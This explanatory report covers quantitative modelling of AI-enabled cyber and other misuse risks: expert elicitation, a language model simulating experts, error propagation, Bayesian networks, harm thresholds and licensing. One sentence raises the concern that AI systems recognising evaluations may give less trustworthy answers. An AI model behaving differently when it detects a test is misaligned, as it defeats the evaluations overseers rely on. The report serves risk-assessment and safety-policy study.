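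### From test scores to dollars

Murray, Barrett and most of their colleagues work at SaferAI, the non-profit whose staff graded the companies' frameworks. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Split each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI.
4. Choose tests of AI systems whose results bear on those factors.
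5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given test score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range of possible losses.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateurs sending deceptive emails to governments stealing secrets. For each kind they calculate

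expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 1,000 criminals each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If an AI system attracts 200 more criminals, lets each make 30 attempts, and raises the success rate to 8%, the loss rises to $576 million. Together the three changes nearly triple the loss, though none would double it alone.

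To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers divide it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. They keep only the steps whose failure would stop the attack, then multiply those steps' chances of success. They considered modelling every path through a typical network but decided against it, partly because data on specific networks are scarce and making so many estimates could lead to overfitting. Advocates of simple rules also give overfitting as a reason to leave out information.

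The figures for a world without AI come from police, security companies and past cases, mostly from the two or three years before criminals used AI widely. To measure the ability of AI systems, Murray and colleagues examined two dozen hacking tests and kept two. Cybench has 40 security puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers measure a system's ability by the hardest task it can solve. Some of the nine attacks begin with a deceptive message, but neither test measures skill at deceiving people, so the researchers use hacking scores as a rough substitute.

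### Nine experts and their simulated colleagues

No data exist on how the number of ransomware attacks changes with an AI model's Cybench score, so Murray and colleagues asked experts. They invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to judge one scenario, in which criminals lock a small company's files and demand payment. For each factor and level of AI ability, every expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters, and privately revised their estimates. This is a version of the Delphi method, which lets experts learn from one another while limiting the pressure to agree.

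With ten factors and five levels of ability, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. If each estimate, with its range and written reason, takes 15 minutes, two rounds take each expert 25 hours, and nine experts need 225 hours for one scenario. All nine scenarios would take about 2,000 hours, more than one person's working year. The AI team of four has about 320 hours in its two weeks. Murray and colleagues say the process takes weeks or months even for one scenario, because specialists fit it around other work.

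The experts agreed more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers. Their estimates of quantities spread further apart as the hypothetical AI system became more capable, so the model's results are least certain for the systems that worry people most. Some experts whose guesses were far from the group's average gave suitably wide ranges, but others gave narrow ones. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, probably because the expert had overlooked that value.

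To save time, the researchers also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds. In the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies three quantities, if all three were 70% lower than the human experts', the total would be about 3% of the human figure (0.3³). The increases in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates were much larger than those from the model's, in some cases more than ten times larger.

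The simulated experts sometimes predicted less extra harm from a more capable AI system, which makes little sense because that system could also do everything the weaker one could. Their estimates also differed less from one another than the human experts' did, perhaps because all five were the same language model. Nobody knows the true values, so even perfect agreement with the human experts would not show that the language model's estimates were accurate. Jackson and colleagues add that the method is circular because it uses a language model to estimate the danger of language models. As these systems become better at recognising evaluations, their estimates may become less trustworthy.

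In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the models' estimates of expected loss. A system that could solve every task in both tests would raise them considerably further. AI did not consistently help amateurs more than skilled attackers, or the reverse, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, a few very large losses pulled the average loss from the human estimates above three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

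### How errors multiply

A product of uncertain factors is more uncertain than any one of them. Suppose a model multiplies five factors and the true value of each could be three times higher or lower than the estimate. If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel out, and the result is uncertain by a factor of

3^√5 ≈ 12

in either direction. The square root appears because multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and the spread of a sum of *n* independent errors grows with √*n*. A best estimate of $10 million then means a range from about $0.9 million to $117 million. The table shows the uncertainty for different numbers of factors, each uncertain by a factor of three.

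| Number of factors | Errors independent | Errors partly correlated (0.5) | Errors identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 | 70 | 243 |
| 10 | 32 | about 3,500 | 59,049 |

A team can still use such an estimate to make decisions. If the best estimate of the harm is $1 billion, the range runs from $86 million to $12 billion, and safeguards that cost $30 million and prevent all of the harm are worthwhile anywhere in that range. If the best estimate is $10 million, the choice depends on whether the team uses that middle value or the average. If the range covers 90% of the possibilities and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about three times the middle value, or $30 million. The team would reject the safeguards if it used the middle value, but would find the choice nearly even if it used the average.

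The AI team can use the same arithmetic to choose its next test. Suppose the team knows four factors to within a factor of 1.5, but knows the number of criminals who would try the system only to within a factor of 10. The product is uncertain by a factor of about 11.5. Measuring one of the four better-known factors exactly would reduce this only to about 11, while learning the exact number of criminals would reduce it to just over 2. A survey of criminal forums might therefore be a better use of the team's two weeks than another hacking test.

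Correlated errors are more damaging, and they are likely here. Suppose an attack has five steps and an expert gives each a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. But the expert may think the AI system is equally likely to be good at hacking, with a 90% chance of success at every step, or bad at it, with a 10% chance. In that case, the attack succeeds about 30% of the time. Assuming the steps are independent would then be the same mistake as treating two pumps as independent when one mechanic services both. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by fixing the AI system's test score and asking for the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did.

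*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes representing such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect others. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In the example, arrows would run from the AI system's hacking skill to all five steps. A network can also include defences, and analysts can update its probabilities when new test results or incidents arrive. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but have a simpler structure based on the steps of an attack.

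Adding links to a network requires more estimates. A yes-or-no variable that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. If the probabilities come from a few experts, adding links can replace the error of assumed independence with errors in many guesses. Standard networks also cannot represent loops, such as attackers changing their methods after defenders respond.

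### Expected harm from cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to find minimum thresholds that every AI company could adopt and outsiders could check. For the misuse of AI they begin with a shorter version of SaferAI's formula:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate, made outside their study, that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on surveys of victims in Britain and the United States and on global spending on security. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but many victims never report a crime. Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, then estimate how much each would increase if anyone could pay to use a model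 as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows three of the ten.

| Attack | Yearly attempts without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Extra yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords with fake messages | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
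| Disrupting critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.007 billion |

The total for all ten is $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues call the inputs "author-calibrated priors for illustration", and chose the numbers of attempts, success rates and harms so that the ten baseline figures add up to $500 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the extra harm comes from common, unsophisticated crimes, but this share partly depends on how they divided the baseline. They leave out any help AI gives defenders.

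The 60% success rate comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in six of ten runs. Multiplying estimates for the separate stages of an attack gives a success rate of 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this sevenfold gap but don't resolve it. Using the lower rate would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

The choice to count only extra attempts matters more, because it leaves out existing criminals who start using the model and succeed more often. If those who carry out the six more common kinds of attack reached the success rates assumed for the extra attempts, the total would rise by another $96.5 billion, to about $164 billion.

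Anterola and colleagues compare their estimates with the $1 billion of damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53. The comparison is loose, because the law refers to a single incident and the model adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Still, the baseline interval for public access, $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, is entirely above that threshold. If the company sold access only to customers it had vetted, the central estimate would fall to $0.32 billion. That figure assumes that vetting and monitoring remove more than 99% of the harm, but Anterola and colleagues have no measurements of that reduction.

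### Where Anterola and colleagues use rules

Anterola and colleagues built a risk model that estimates the harm from cyberattacks in dollars, but they propose setting the lowest threshold with a separate rule. The rule requires stronger safeguards once an AI system can complete the entire simulated network attack within a fixed computing budget. They say this rule would stand even if the dollar figures changed. The model would not put the threshold there, because it estimates that even a system that never completed the attack would add about $50 billion of harm a year by helping with simpler crimes.

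The rule is easier to check than the model, but its result depends on the number of runs. A company must act when the lower confidence limit on the completion rate is above zero. This condition is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the result, but with the chosen statistical method, the limit is above zero whenever at least one run succeeds, so one success in ten runs is enough to require action. A system that succeeds in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of failing all ten. By the rule of three, it would take about 60 runs to make it unlikely that such a system fails every time.

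GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs and Claude Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI had a cyber threshold and classified GPT-5.5 as High. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded more often but did not trigger a cyber threshold because Anthropic had none. Under the proposed rule, both companies would have needed stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues suggest further thresholds for more advanced systems, covering the ability to find software flaws and to break into well-defended targets.

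Neither approach yet works for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, but there are too few past attacks to estimate how often people would try, how often they would succeed or how many would die. The structure of the model is also uncertain. If an attacker must get through one difficult stage by a single route with a 5% chance of success, that stage blocks 95% of attempts, but if there are three independent routes, each with the same chance, it blocks only 86%. A simple rule would need a test that covers the whole process, leaves room for AI systems to improve on their current scores, and has been validated by several organisations. No existing test meets all three requirements. The nearest equivalents are trials in which people plan an attack with and without AI, but only Anthropic runs trials that cover nearly every stage, and outsiders cannot repeat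 them. Anterola and colleagues therefore do not set a threshold, but they specify the evidence that one would need.

They consider it infeasible to model the harm from automating AI research because nothing like it has happened. They propose a rule with a single cue, under which a company crosses the threshold if its AI systems improve at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. They measure improvement with a capability index that combines many tests into one score. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161, up from 145 for the best Anthropic model of 134 days earlier, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. This was 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, so Anthropic did not cross the threshold.

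The factor of five comes from the companies' wording. OpenAI refers to progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months", and Anthropic to a doubled pace over a year. If several months means three, each gives one extra year of progress, since (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1 and (2 − 1) × 1 = 1. But the equivalence holds only at those two points. A company that progressed at four times the trend for a year would gain three extra years of progress without triggering the proposed rule. A rule based on total extra progress would fix this with no additional data.

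Anterola and colleagues' choice between a model and a rule depends on what can be measured, not only on how much evidence exists. They model cyberattacks because losses can be counted, and use a rule for AI research because its speed can be measured, even though its harm cannot. A simple rule needs at least one reliable cue, and in biology they have neither a record of harm nor a good test to provide one.

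### Harms nobody has listed

All of these calculations begin with a list of scenarios, so the total leaves out any harm that isn't on the list. Bayesian networks have the same limitation, because analysts can add a variable for a new danger only after they have learned of it some other way.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem with a systematic search. Instead of starting from familiar attacks, assessors work through a catalogue of an AI system's abilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They ask how each could contribute to harm, alone or with others, and consider incompetence as well as skill. They also work backward from possible harms to the features that could cause them. For each scenario they estimate

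P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Assessors record likelihood as a broad band instead of an exact probability, then combine it with a severity band in a risk matrix. This avoids false precision, but two dangers in the same cell can differ widely in expected harm. Murray and colleagues warn that searching for risk scenarios can produce an overwhelming number of them, so assessors still have to choose which ones to study.

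*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes a method that doesn't rely on a catalogue. One team would write detailed stories of possible disasters, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, given the street corner, the bomb's size and the wind direction.

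Suppose past incidents suggest an average loss of $1 million a year. If the writers describe a $10 billion disaster and the underwriters give it a yearly chance of one in 1,000, it adds $10 million to the expected yearly loss, ten times the average from past incidents. The underwriters can also reduce exaggerated fears by giving a vivid but implausible story a tiny probability. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the two teams independent so that the people who invent a disaster don't also decide how likely it is.

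The process can uncover harms that nobody had imagined. Underwriters are used to working from records of claims, but they have none for a new kind of AI disaster. Wisakanto and colleagues' catalogue makes it easier to see which areas assessors have covered, while story writers are freer to think of harms outside any catalogue. A company could use both methods to extend its list of harms, but nobody could tell how many were still missing.

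### Checking and maintaining a model

Analysts can test a flood model against records of floods, but the experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe had no such record for AI catastrophes and did not agree on what standard a model should meet instead. People behind both SaferAI's method and the Bayesian-network proposal helped write the workshop report. Their doubts are more convincing because they have reason to be hopeful about such models.

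Analysts can partly check a model by varying each input to see whether the conclusions change. They can also test a single link in the model with an experiment, such as a trial that measures how much better novice hackers do with an AI system than without one. A model is not ready for use until it passes these checks, and even then it may be wrong.

Risk models also go out of date. When Murray and colleagues linked Cybench scores to probabilities in 2025, the leading system they used had solved 55% of the tasks. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out Cybench as an indicator because scores had reached about 93%. A risk model based on Cybench would need a new test and new expert estimates.

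The workshop participants generally thought that events such as a much more capable AI system or a new type of attack should trigger updates to risk models, and that updating on a fixed schedule was not enough. They suggested listing each model's assumptions, with the evidence for each, so that analysts can quickly see which ones a new event has overturned. But they worried that there were too few people and too little money to keep the models current. The Rasmussen reactor study took 70 person-years, and reactors change far more slowly than AI systems.

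Many participants doubted that complex models are worthwhile with such poor data, since extra detail can give a false impression of accuracy. They favoured several simpler models with different assumptions over one large model. Analysts can be more confident in results on which the models agree, and can use disagreements to identify which assumption matters most. Agreement is weaker evidence when every model relies on the same experts or test.

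### Finding weak points and licensing releases

A model can rank safeguards correctly even if its estimate of total harm is badly wrong. If the $500 billion baseline in Anterola and colleagues' model is five times too high, correcting it would lower every estimate by the same proportion, and vetted access would still look much safer than public access. A company could therefore use the model to compare safeguards even if the dollar figures are unreliable. The ranking could still be wrong if an error affects one safeguard more than another, for example if the model underestimates how easily criminals can evade vetting.

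A regulator deciding whether to license a release needs to know the total risk. Jackson and colleagues note that many current risk models may give only a lower limit, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower limit is not enough to justify approving a release. It can justify refusing one if the harms in the covered scenarios are already too large, provided the estimates for those scenarios are not too high.

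In Anterola and colleagues' model, the central estimate for vetted access is $0.32 billion a year, below the $1 billion reference. An approval based on that estimate would be fragile, because the estimate passes $1 billion if vetting and monitoring let through just over three times the assumed amount of misuse. Anterola and colleagues say the calculation should not determine release decisions.

A company that wants a licence also has a reason to choose favourable estimates, as banks did with their internal models. If it lowers each of five factors by 20%, the estimated harm falls by two-thirds. Each change would be well within the range experts consider plausible, so an auditor would find it hard to object to any one.

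Anterola and colleagues suggest a more practical use of the total, which is to set a limit on how much dangerous use safeguards can let through. To keep the expected harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut dangerous use to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. The limit ranges from 0.7% to 7% across the interval for the baseline. An auditor could test the safeguards directly, for example by measuring how often people with false identities get an account and how often monitoring misses an attack. Safeguards that let through 20% would fail anywhere in that interval. Because nobody has measured the baseline well, it is unclear whether safeguards that let through 3% would pass.
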